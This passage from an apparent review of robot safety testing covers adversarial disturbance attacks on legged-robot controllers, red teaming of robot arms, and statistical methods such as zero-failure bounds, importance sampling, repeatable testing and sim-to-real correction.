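| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° of error about each axis | Yes |
| Outside forces on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis | No |

The orientation limit comes from a test on a flat indoor floor, where ANYmal's estimate was off by almost 3° at worst compared with a motion-capture system. Shi and colleagues did not disturb the joint sensor readings because those sensors' errors are negligible. They also allowed each disturbance to change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

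The opponent lost a point for every time step in which the robot did not fail. It gained smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the joint torques above their limits. Without other constraints, opponents tended to switch abruptly between extreme output values. Training therefore penalised large network weights, which limits how much a small change in the state can change the output.

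The opponent made the robot fall on flat ground in simulation using only false commands and orientation errors. The same attack destabilised the real ANYmal, and the experimenters stopped the run to protect the hardware just before the robot fell. When they scaled the orientation error down to 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is real, although the hardware test is a demonstration and doesn't give a failure rate.

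Within these limits, no single type of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or foot forces) could make the robot fall in simulation, but any two together could. This controller would therefore have passed a test suite that checks each type separately.

Shi and colleagues also compared the trained opponent with ordinary push tests, using a simpler controller that walked forwards at 0.4 m/s without sensing the terrain. They tried constant pushes, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions and short impacts, all with forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained opponent caused one every time. The comparison somewhat favours the opponent because it could change its push as often as the controller acted. Random pushes that changed equally fast would have been a fairer baseline.

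People did only slightly better than the random pushes. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to knock over the simulated robot with a joystick, using pushes and false steering commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot lasted an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds against them. A trained opponent needed 1.38 seconds, even though Shi and colleagues limited it to five changes a second and withheld the joint readings, which the volunteers could not see either.

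### What retraining changed

Shi and colleagues then retrained the contest controller in simulation, replacing its usual random disturbances with the opponent's attacks 5 per cent of the time. They kept the share small because constant attacks can make a controller overcautious. A new opponent could not topple the retrained controller even with orientation errors of up to 5°. On the real robot, it withstood the new attacks while the operator applied extra disturbances. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original version had quickly lost it.

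Retraining had little effect on normal walking. Across four types of terrain, the error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s.

A controller may still have a weakness even if a second attack fails to expose it. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded an opponent for lowering the controller's own training score. This opponent made the robot walk badly but never knocked it over, whereas their usual reward produced falls. Someone who had tested the controller only against the poorly designed opponent would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

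Retraining can also repair one weakness and leave another. Shi and colleagues trained a controller with pushes mostly along its direction of travel, and an opponent soon made it fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, it resisted pushes to the left, but a new opponent made it fall by pushing it to the right. A second round of retraining improved its resistance to those pushes too.

Each training run tends to settle on one way of making the robot fail. Shi and colleagues changed the rewards to produce three kinds of failure: falls, collisions between the body and a leg, and overloaded knee motors. They acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every kind of failure. The same kind of attack also worked in simulation against a classical model-predictive controller on another four-legged robot, so the problem is not limited to learned controllers.

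### Later work on legged robots

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to the Unitree G1. The opponent can falsify the robot's body readings and its map of the ground, alter the controller's commands to the joints, and change the response and torque of the motors. Each attack also lowers the opponent's score, so it has to be selective about when it attacks.

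In one simulated run, the opponent did nothing while the robot was on flat ground, then attacked briefly as the robot was about to climb stairs, making it fall. Random disturbances within the same limits were much less effective. The opponent still defeated a controller that Zhang and colleagues had trained with such random disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues used these attacks mainly for training. They alternated between improving the opponent and improving the controller, then tested the trained controller on a real G1 robot, with 20 attempts on each terrain.

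| Terrain | Success after training with random disturbances | Success after training with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 30° slopes | 55% | 90% |
| 16 cm stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

With only 20 attempts each, the differences on gravel, sand and grass could be chance, but those on slopes and stairs are less likely to be. The terrain tests are also independent of the opponent, so they show that the training helped with ordinary difficulties as well as attacks.

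The opponent had to attack at a moderate rate. When it attacked at every step, the controller became so cautious that it performed worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with random disturbances. When the penalty for attacking was too high, the opponent attacked too rarely to be useful.

Researchers still disagree about which reward the adversary should get. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the negative of the controller's reward against a simulated four-legged robot, to avoid designing extra terms by hand. The same reward failed to produce falls for Shi and colleagues. It may still be useful for finding disturbances that slow a robot down or waste energy, but a reward tied to the failure set seems better for safety testing.

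### Stress-testing the SPARK safety filters

In the SPARK study by Ghosh and colleagues, a simulated G1 robot had to reach for a goal while a safety filter altered its movements to avoid obstacles. They set the severity of each disturbance in advance, so their method is closest to a small grid search. No opponent searched for failures, although they describe the study as adversarial.

The baseline comparison used three random seeds for each filter. The sliding-mode filter had the fewest time steps in collision. The potential-field filter, which steers the robot as if obstacles repelled it, had the most, but it came closest to the goal.

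Besides adding obstacles, the stress tests changed two things:

- **Noise:** random errors in the distances that the filter received, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10.
- **Delay:** obstacle information up to ten simulation steps old.

The noise and delay affected only the information that reached the filter, not the obstacles' positions in the simulation, so the collision counts reflect true distances.

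Crowding affected the robot's task performance as well as its safety. As the number of obstacles rose from 5 to 30, the average distance from the goal rose from 0.062 to 0.143 with the potential-field filter, but only from 0.048 to 0.068 with the sliding-mode filter. Even low and medium levels of noise badly hurt the potential-field filter's performance, while the control barrier function and sublevel safe set filters remained fairly stable.

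The noise and delay levels are not based on measurements of a real sensor, unlike the 3° limit in the ANYmal study, so it is hard to tell whether "high" noise is common or almost impossible in practice. Some runs also produced repeated messages that the filter had found no solution, meaning no available movement met all its constraints. Ghosh and colleagues did not count these messages, but a search could use them as an early warning and move the obstacles towards arrangements that produce more of them.

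### Attacks on robot arms

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm fail at grasping, inserting parts precisely or opening drawers. "Red teaming" means deliberately looking for weaknesses as an attacker would.

For grasping, the experimenters chose 22 everyday objects that the arm's grasp-planning network could already pick up at least a quarter of the time, and made 64 grasp attempts per object in random positions. A vision-language model selected the points at which to deform each object. Its points caused severe failures after fewer search steps than points chosen by people, without larger changes in shape. For the drawers, points chosen by hand were enough to cause almost complete failure immediately.

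*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tries to find weaknesses in controllers that rely mainly on camera images, without running the robot arm in each new situation. An image generator edits recorded pictures, for example by adding an unfamiliar object, and keeps the lighting, shadows and composition consistent within each picture. Anomaly detection then helps predict which changes will make the controller fail. Testers can examine many changes this way with little effort, but a predicted failure is weaker evidence than an observed one, so they would still have to recreate the most worrying scenes with the real arm.

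### How plausible are the attacks?

The studies limit their disturbances in different ways and produce different kinds of results.

| Study | What keeps the disturbances plausible | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A model of how likely each disturbance is | One failure, intended to be the most likely |
| Shi and colleagues | Limits on size and rate of change, plus a penalty on abrupt behaviour | A test policy that usually causes one kind of failure |
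| Zhang and colleagues | The same limits as for random training disturbances, plus a penalty on abrupt behaviour | A test policy that attacks at weak moments |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Levels chosen in advance | Collision counts at each level |
| *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* | Small changes in shape | Altered objects that cause failures |
| *Predictive Red Teaming* | Realistic image edits | Predictions of which changes cause failures |

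None of these outputs is a probability of failure in actual use. For example, an opponent succeeded in every run against Shi and colleagues' simpler controller, but that success rate applies only to a robot facing that opponent.

The choice of limits can decide whether a robot passes. Suppose each push on the overcorrecting robot may differ from the previous one by at most 0.4 m/s. This rules out the failing sequences and their mirror images. The highest speed any permitted sequence can produce is then 0.5 m/s, so the robot passes every test with its controller unchanged.

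Limits on an attack's size and rate do not restrict its timing. An orientation error of 3° is realistic for ANYmal, but Shi and colleagues do not show how often such an error would follow the opponent's pattern while someone gave the matching commands. Ordinary sensor noise is not timed to coincide with a robot's first step onto a staircase. The attacks therefore show which failures are possible within realistic limits, but working out how often they would happen requires a probability model like the one in adaptive stress testing.

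## What can be inferred from the number of passes and failures?

To estimate how often a robot will fall in use, a tester has to infer a probability from a count of passes and failures. The same count can support very different claims depending on how the tester chose the runs.

### What a series of passes establishes

Suppose that every run fails with the same probability r, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance of N passes in a row is then (1 − r)ᴺ. The tester wants to claim that r is at most ε, and accepts a chance of at most β of passing a robot that is worse than that. A robot only slightly worse than ε is the hardest to catch, and it passes all N runs with a probability of almost (1 − ε)ᴺ. The tester therefore needs

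(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the *zero-failure bound*:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Weng and colleagues use this bound to validate almost safe sets, so they count a run as a pass only if the robot also stays within the set of states they are examining.

| Failure rate to rule out (ε) | Passes needed at 95% confidence (β = 0.05) | Passes needed at 99.99% confidence (β = 0.0001) |
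|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 88 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 917 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 9,206 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.99 per cent only triples the number of runs needed, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The formula also works in reverse. After m passes without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most

ε = 1 − exp(ln β / m).

If a single controller had kept Digit upright through all 36 blows from the ram, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so a robot that falls after one blow in thirteen could pass such a test.

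The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test catches bad robots. Of robots that fail more than 8 per cent of the time, fewer than one in twenty would pass all 36 runs. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular robot is good enough, which also depends on how many of the robots sent for testing are bad.

Reports should also state whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials put the success rate at 83.2 per cent or more. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions. The one-sided formula above gives 86.1 per cent for the same trials.

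A zero-failure test can also reject good robots. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a 1 per cent limit, yet it has only a 40 per cent chance of passing 917 runs in a row. The manufacturer will be tempted to dismiss a single failure as a fluke and restart the count. But with unlimited restarts, even a robot that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time will eventually pass 299 runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. A fairer plan permits one failure from the start. The tester then needs 473 runs instead of 299 to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

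### When the bound applies

The runs have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose a laboratory makes six runs in each of six sessions, and the floor's friction on the day determines whether all six runs in a session pass or fail. If all 36 runs pass, they count as only six independent passes, and the bound rises from 8 to 39 per cent. A long run also counts as only one trial, even if it lasts 1,000 time steps.

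The starting states must also be drawn at random from a stated distribution. The air pressure in the Digit tests rose step by step, so even 36 passes would not have been a random sample from any distribution.

The controller must stay the same throughout the tests. Retraining breaks this condition, and so do smaller changes. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or the amount of past sensor data fed to the network changes the system under test. If engineers change the controller after a fall, the count restarts from zero.

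Finally, the claim covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. For the simulated robot that withstood 100 combined pushes from the left, the formula gives a failure rate of at most about 3 per cent. That figure is correct, but it doesn't apply to pushes from the right, which toppled the same robot in half the trials.

### The distance to the rates for safety functions

A manufacturer relying on testing alone would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to demonstrate performance level d (fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours) at 95 per cent confidence. That is 340 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 3.4 years for a hundred robots. Level e would take ten times as long.

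Engineers can't calculate the failure rate of a learned balance controller by adding up the failure rates of its parts, as they do for an emergency stop, so they have to estimate it by testing. Suppose that a humanoid in a factory gets one serious shove in every 200 working hours and that every fall is dangerous. To have fewer than one dangerous fall per million hours, it must fall after fewer than one in 5,000 shoves. Showing this takes about 15,000 shoves without a fall, or 500 hours of testing at two minutes per shove.

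If only one fall in ten could hurt somebody, because people usually keep their distance, about 1,500 pushes would be enough. But the manufacturer would then need evidence for the one-in-ten figure. Fences, distance and soft padding can reduce the number of pushes needed in this way, and are probably more realistic than testing with millions of pushes.

### Comparing two controllers

Most published tests are too small to rank controllers that are close in quality. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 independent trials per controller to detect the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent four times out of five. Many studies use about 20. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, discusses a published example in which two controllers differed by 18 percentage points after 20 evaluations each, but there was still more than a one-in-ten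 chance that the apparently worse controller was the better one.

For a single success rate, the review suggests about 100 physical runs, which keeps the margin of error to at most ten percentage points either way. It also describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that made 50 physical runs per task, controller and condition. The evaluators did not know which controller they were watching, and the order was random. These precautions guard against evaluators shoving more gently when a robot looks unsteady.

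A margin of error of ten percentage points is good enough for comparing robots that often fail, but useless for a robot that falls once in 50,000 pushes. Testers can use importance sampling to estimate failure rates that low.

### Importance sampling

Suppose pushes on a robot are either gentle or hard, and one in 10,000 is hard in use. The robot falls after a fifth of the hard pushes and never after a gentle one, so its failure rate in use is 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002. A tester who drew pushes at these natural frequencies would need almost five million runs to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent.

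Instead, the tester makes one push in ten a hard one. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for this:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ ψ(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where n is the number of runs, x is the situation in a run, and ψ(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The nominal distribution p gives the probability of the situation in use, and q gives its probability in the test.

| | Gentle push | Hard push |
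|---|---|---|
| Probability in use, p | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Probability in the test, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight, p/q | 1.11 | 0.001 |
| Runs out of 1,000 | about 900 | about 100 |

With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, all under hard pushes and each weighted by 0.001, the estimated failure probability is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.000011 to 0.000029, which seems remarkably precise for 1,000 runs.

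Suppose that one of the 900 gentle pushes had also made the robot fall. This failure would have a weight of 1.11, so it would add 0.00111 to the estimate, about 55 times the previous estimate. The new estimate of 0.00113 would be far outside the interval.

The interval was so narrow because it reflected only the variation among the observed results. By the zero-failure bound, 900 gentle pushes without a fall are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.33 per cent for such pushes. Since nearly all pushes in use are gentle, the overall rate could be more than 160 times the estimate. Even if the robot fell after only one gentle push in 10,000, its true failure rate would be six times the estimate, and nine test programmes out of ten would produce no falls from gentle pushes.

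Using a larger share of hard pushes makes this problem worse, even though the estimate looks more precise. If 99 per cent of the runs use hard pushes, the estimate is still about 0.00002, but the calculated margin shrinks from 43 to 12 per cent of the estimate. Only about ten runs then use gentle pushes, and a fall in any one of them would multiply the estimate by 5,000. A search that never tries gentle pushes can't find such a failure, so its estimate converges, with a small calculated margin, on a figure that may be far too low.

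A robot that usually survives hard pushes may still fall after a gentler one. Digit fell after one blow and recovered from a harder one, so a tester has to check gentle pushes too.

One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the nominal distribution. In one of their 2025 experiments, Weng and colleagues did this for 10 per cent of the runs and let a search choose the rest. No weight can then exceed 10, because every situation is at least a tenth as likely in the test as in use. Weng and colleagues also mention capping large weights. That makes the estimate steadier, but it would understate the failures that matter here, which occur in situations much more likely in use than in the test.

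Any error in p also makes the weights wrong. If hard pushes are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true rate of failures from hard pushes is ten times the estimate. For cars, researchers can derive p from large records of human driving, but no comparable records exist for pushes on humanoids.

### Getting the same answer in two laboratories

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed for an estimate without making the estimate repeatable. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) reran NADE, a published simulation test for automated cars that uses importance sampling to estimate collision risk. They repeated the test 100 times on the same driving software and got a different estimate each time. The number of runs also varied widely, reaching nearly 90,000 for this software but only about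 4,000 for two others that generally drove worse.

Capito and colleagues blame NADE's stopping rule, which ends the test when the *relative half-width*, the margin of error divided by the estimate, falls below a threshold. The tester calculates both from the results so far, so a misleading early sample can end the test too soon. A laboratory also can't tell in advance how many runs it will need.

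They propose two requirements. A test is *β-repeatable* if two executions on the same robot report exactly the same number with probability at least 1 − β. (This β is the permitted chance of disagreement and is unrelated to the β in the zero-failure bound.) A β-repeatable test is *γ-reliable* if it never takes more than γ runs for any robot in the programme.

Two random estimates will hardly ever be identical to the last digit, so their method rounds them:

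1. The organiser divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of width α and places the first boundary at random. All laboratories receive the same boundaries.
2. Each laboratory calculates how many runs it needs, makes them and computes the importance-sampling estimate.
3. It reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate.

The laboratories disagree only if a boundary falls between their two estimates. With random boundaries, the probability of this is the distance between the estimates divided by α. The method therefore requires enough runs to keep each estimate's average error below βα/2. Two estimates are then less than βα apart on average, and the chance of disagreement is at most β.

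The number of runs is

n = exp(D + c).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the test frequencies q are from the nominal frequencies p. It is the average of ln(p/q) over situations drawn from p. The laboratory raises the margin c until

r̄ · (exp(−c/4) + 2√P) ≤ βτ/(1 + β),

where r̄ is the highest risk expected of any robot in the programme, τ is the permitted error in the reported number, and P is the probability that ln(p/q) exceeds D + c/2. Because c is divided by four in the exponent, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of runs by about sixteen. In ordinary sampling it multiplies them by four.

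### What the repeatability cost

Capito and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated pendulum, a one-metre rod that a weak motor has to keep upright after a push. They tested three controllers and could calculate the true risks almost exactly by trying the whole range of pushes in small steps. With β = 0.4 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula required 145,800 runs. All the risk estimates were within the permitted error, and a hundred repetitions gave the same estimate every time for each controller, whereas the relative half-width rule never gave the same estimate twice.

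The perfect agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the intervals were 0.14 wide and the highest expected risk was 0.3, so only about three answers were possible.

The formula with D and c also seems to require too many runs. It guarantees a chance of exceeding the permitted error that is far smaller than any laboratory needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives 265 ordinary runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence. Capito and colleagues also describe a simpler repeatable method, taken from learning theory, that does not account for how p and q differ. At the pendulum's settings it needs about 7,300 runs, 28 times as many as accuracy alone requires. Lowering the permitted chance of disagreement from 40 to 10 per cent would raise that factor to 625. Capito and colleagues advise using whichever method requires fewer runs.

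The second subject was Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot that moves only forwards and backwards. It walked at up to 1 m/s in either direction while a force of up to 80 newtons switched on and off or changed direction between 0.1 and 10 times a second. One of its two controllers was based on a simple physical model, and the other used reinforcement learning. With a permitted error of 0.2, each test took 10,939 runs. In all 35 repetitions, the learned controller was the riskier of the two.

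With the relative half-width rule, 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of one test on each controller ranked the two in the opposite order to the majority. If the majority was right, a buyer relying on a single pair of tests would have had about a 3 per cent chance of choosing the wrong controller. Nobody knows the true risks for Rabbit. The intervals were 0.29 wide and each result could be off by 0.2, so two neighbouring results would not by themselves have proved a difference. There was also no data on how often such pushes occur, so Capito and colleagues had to assume a nominal distribution.

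### A cheaper method and its flaws

The 2025 study by Weng and colleagues extends the idea to any *statistical query*, meaning any estimate of an average from samples, such as fall rates, positioning errors or how well a robot follows commands. The laboratories no longer need to choose their runs in the same way, as long as each estimate is accurate enough and every laboratory uses the same intervals.

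"Accurate enough" means within γ of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − c. (Here γ is an error and no longer a number of runs.) The interval width is

α = 2γ · (1 − √(1 − (1 − β)/(1 − c)²)),

and rounding to the midpoint increases the possible error to γ + α/2. At the settings used for most of the experiments, c = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this nearly doubles it.

The laboratory stops when the variation in its own results shows that the estimate is accurate enough. The rule comes from a standard result, the empirical Bernstein inequality:

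γ ≥ √(2v · ln(2/c)/n) + 7M · ln(2/c)/(3(n − 1)),

where v is the variance of the weighted results so far and M is the largest value that a weighted result can take. If the results vary little, the test ends early.

| Test | Runs per test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| G1 humanoid returning its hand to a point | 598–601 | 196 of 200 tests matched the reference |
| NADE, simulated cars | About 80 times fewer than NADE's usual average | 95 of 100 pairs |
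| Simulated G1 following walking commands | 442 with the best method, up to 650 with plain random sampling | All 40 tests |
| Physical G1 following walking commands | 240 and 222 | The one pair of tests |

These are good results, but the theory behind them is weaker than Weng and colleagues claim. They state that two laboratories will agree at least 90 per cent of the time for any set of intervals, but if the true value lies on a boundary, each laboratory's estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side. The two then agree about half the time, however many runs they make. The 2024 method deals with this by placing the boundaries at random. The 2025 proof also contains a mistake in an integral. With random boundaries and estimates spread evenly over the permitted range, the correct figure is about 65 per cent. The experiments probably did better because the estimates were much closer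 together than the rule required.

The stopping rule printed in the study also has M² where the standard inequality has M. This matters most for NADE, where Weng and colleagues set M to 0.0001, so squaring makes it 10,000 times smaller. With M unsquared, their settings would require more than 400,000 runs. Even if M were set to the largest value they observed, 0.00000034, the test would take at least 1,400. They report that their longest test took about 1/600 as many runs as the longest original test. If the original was the 2024 study's test of nearly 90,000 runs, theirs took about 150. The estimates clustered around the known risk, so the method may work well here in practice, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover it.

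The tests on the physical G1 give the best indication of how much testing repeatability requires outside simulation. For the hand-positioning test, the ISO standard for robot arms recommends 20 to 50 samples per point, and the repeatable version took about 600. In the walking test, the robot followed random commands of up to 0.3 m/s forwards, backwards and sideways while turning. The first round took three days, and the second, a week later, took one day. Both gave a tracking error of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 in simulation.

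These figures do not establish the clear gap between simulation and reality that Weng and colleagues see in them. The intervals were 0.076 wide, so 0.39 and 0.47 are neighbouring values, and each could be off by 0.078. A true error of 0.43 in both cases would fit. The agreement between the two physical tests is a single instance, from one laboratory and one robot.

Rounding can't add information. If a standard sets a pass mark, the laboratories need to agree on whether the robot passes, and rounding won't stop them from disagreeing about a robot close to the mark.

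### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Physical runs are expensive and simulated ones are biased. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) measured that bias for a small robot arm by running the same episodes in both settings. Every controller scored higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 episodes the simulated arm succeeded and the real one failed, and in 10 the reverse happened. One controller put an object in a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of the nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

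If a laboratory knows the bias, it can subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, make n runs both ways, each pair with the same object in the same position, and N further runs in simulation only. The estimate is the average of all the simulated results plus the average difference within the pairs:

estimate = mean(simulated) + mean(real − simulated).

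Suppose that a simulated robot falls after 5 per cent of 2,000 pushes. In 60 pushes made both in simulation and on the real robot, the real robot falls six times and the simulated one four times. Adding the difference of 2/60, or 3.3 percentage points, to the simulated rate gives a corrected fall rate of 8.3 per cent.

The precision of this estimate depends on which pushes caused the falls. If the four simulated falls came after pushes that also toppled the real robot, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.9 points for the 60 physical runs alone. If the simulated and real robots fell after entirely different pushes, it is 5.3 points, and the laboratory would have done better to ignore the simulator. Combining simulated and physical results helps only if the differences within the pairs vary less than the physical results do.

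Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and compared physical trials alone with 60 pairs plus simulation.

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a single task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
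| General-purpose, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows concern the same arm, simulator and controller. Leaving out one difficult position removed the benefit, because the simulator could predict the difference between hard and easy positions but not the small differences among the easy ones. A laboratory therefore can't certify a simulator once and assume it will be useful for every test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to distinguish two such correlations, which is more than most studies can collect. Even so, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has already built the paired correction into a benchmark for robot arms.

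Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related technique called control variates, which gives the simulator less influence when it predicts reality poorly. With n pairs, k additional simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(real).

Even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance only to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and physical results. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of physical runs needed by at most about half when the correlation is 0.7, and by at most 9 per cent when it is 0.3.

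For cars, the correlation between simulated and real results can be very high. Luo and colleagues rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. With a correlation of 0.995, 138 real drives plus 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real drives.

Simulation saved almost no real tests for their four-legged robot, however, which was the only legged robot in these studies. They compared how closely it followed speed commands in 200 pairs of real and simulated runs and found a correlation of only 0.07, so 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3 per cent. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. According to Luo and colleagues, it would have taken 38 per cent more real tests to do as well without simulation, but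 that figure leaves out the 50 pairs they used to train the model. When those are included, the method needs 195 pairs to match 200 ordinary runs, and the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen and Weng, 2026) introduced another approach. For each possible value of the robot's true average score, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each physical result before seeing it, using simulators to choose the bets. If that value is the true one, the odds are fair, and the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The tester rules out every value for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95 per cent interval. Poor simulators make the interval wider, but the chance that it misses the true average is still at most 5 per cent.

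Chen and Weng report intervals 52 per cent narrower on average than those of other methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 physical runs or fewer. Doubling the number of runs would narrow an interval by roughly the same amount as the second figure. Their follow-up note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), adapts the method so that the interval remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. This would suit tests on robots that may break before completing the planned number of runs.

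All these methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can hide rare but dangerous behaviour. For rare falls, the zero-failure bound still applies. Suppose a laboratory makes the same 60 pushes in simulation and on the real robot, and the real robot never falls where the simulated one stays up. At 95 per cent confidence, such falls could still follow almost 5 per cent of pushes, and a million more simulated runs would not lower that bound. To show that they follow fewer than one push in 1,000, the laboratory would need 2,995 paired pushes without such a fall.

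## Is any search strategy best for every robot?

In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng and colleagues argue that a tester who knows nothing about a robot can't expect to find a fall in fewer runs by trying the most dangerous pushes first. Under what they call an impossibility theorem, no order of testing finds failures faster than any other when averaged over every conceivable robot. Testers usually know something about a real robot, so a good search can still save them work, but knowledge gained from one robot can mislead them about the next.

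### The same tests in a different order

The theorem applies to testing methods that have the same starting states, pushes, scores and stopping rule, and differ only in the order in which they run tests or how often they run each one. Weng and colleagues call this a *Type-I difference*. For example, one laboratory might start with the hardest pushes while another draws pushes at random, but given enough time, both would try everything. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use different pushes or different reacting opponents.

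The premise is the strong version of the black box, in which every conceivable system f is equally likely. Because digital instruments have limited precision, the numbers of states and pushes are finite, and so is the number of conceivable systems. For two methods A and B, the theorem is

Σ P(g | f, m, A) = Σ P(g | f, m, B),

where g is a particular sequence of m scores, such as "pass, pass, fall", and both sums run over every f. Across all systems, then, the two methods are equally likely to produce any given sequence of results. The stopping rule depends only on those results, so on average neither method finishes sooner. Weng and colleagues adapted this from the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997.

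### Three pushes and eight robots

Suppose there are only three possible tests, sideways pushes of 10, 20 and 30 newtons, and a robot either passes or falls each time. That allows eight kinds of robot. The table shows how many pushes it takes to find the first fall.

| Pushes that topple the robot | Gentlest push first | Hardest push first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 30 N only | 3 | 1 |
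| 20 N only | 2 | 2 |
| 10 N only | 1 | 3 |
| 20 and 30 N | 2 | 1 |
| 10 and 30 N | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 20 N | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| **Average over the seven robots that can fall** | **1.57** | **1.57** |

The other four orders give the same average. Choosing the second push after seeing the result of the first doesn't help either, because two of the four robots that pass the first test fall in the second, whichever push the tester picks.

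### The proof and a gap in it

The general proof uses induction: it establishes the claim for one test, then shows that each further test preserves it. With V possible tests and O possible outcomes for each, there are Oⱽ conceivable robots.

1. Whichever test comes first, exactly one robot in O produces any particular outcome.
2. Suppose that after m tests, the number of robots matching the results so far is the same for every method. The next test is a new one, and the remaining robots produce each of its outcomes equally often. Again, one in O matches.
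3. So Oⱽ⁻ᵐ robots match any given sequence of m outcomes, whichever tests the method chose.
4. Each sequence of scores corresponds to a fixed collection of outcome sequences. Adding up their counts gives the same total for every method.

(The published proof has a different count in the first step, apparently a misprint.)

This argument is sound when each test is a single push with one outcome. Weng and colleagues extend it to runs of several pushes by treating the outcome of each run as independent, which is wrong if two runs begin the same way. Suppose that any untried push has a 50 per cent chance of toppling the robot, and that the robot has just survived a run of two pushes. If the next run repeats the start and first push but changes the second, the robot will survive the first push again, so the chance of a fall is 50 per cent. If both pushes are untried, the chance is 75 per cent.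 So even with a perfect black box, a tester is more likely to find a fall by using runs that don't repeat an earlier beginning.

The proof also assumes that the robot always responds to the same push in the same way. Weng and colleagues expect the theorem to hold for robots that behave partly at random, but they only sketch why. They also leave out identical runs, arguing that a duplicate adds no safety information, but this is true only if the robot is perfectly predictable.

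### Is every conceivable robot equally likely?

If every conceivable system were equally likely, a tester could learn nothing about an untried push from the pushes already made. A robot that had fallen at 19 and 21 newtons would be no more likely to fall at 20 than one that had stayed upright at both. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) analyses the same assumption in machine learning, where it implies that every learning method makes a given level of error in equally many possible situations. If the assumption were literally true, training a robot controller would be pointless, because practice on some terrain would not help it on any other.

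Physics rules out most conceivable systems. Weng and colleagues accept this for their own car tests. A car has limited acceleration, can move sideways only in certain ways, and normally stays still after braking to a stop. They conclude that the theorem does not hold across the whole range of those tests, though it might hold in some part of it. Gravity and momentum constrain a walking robot at least as tightly as these limits constrain a car. Weng and colleagues also concede that their tests of Cassie were not strictly black-box.

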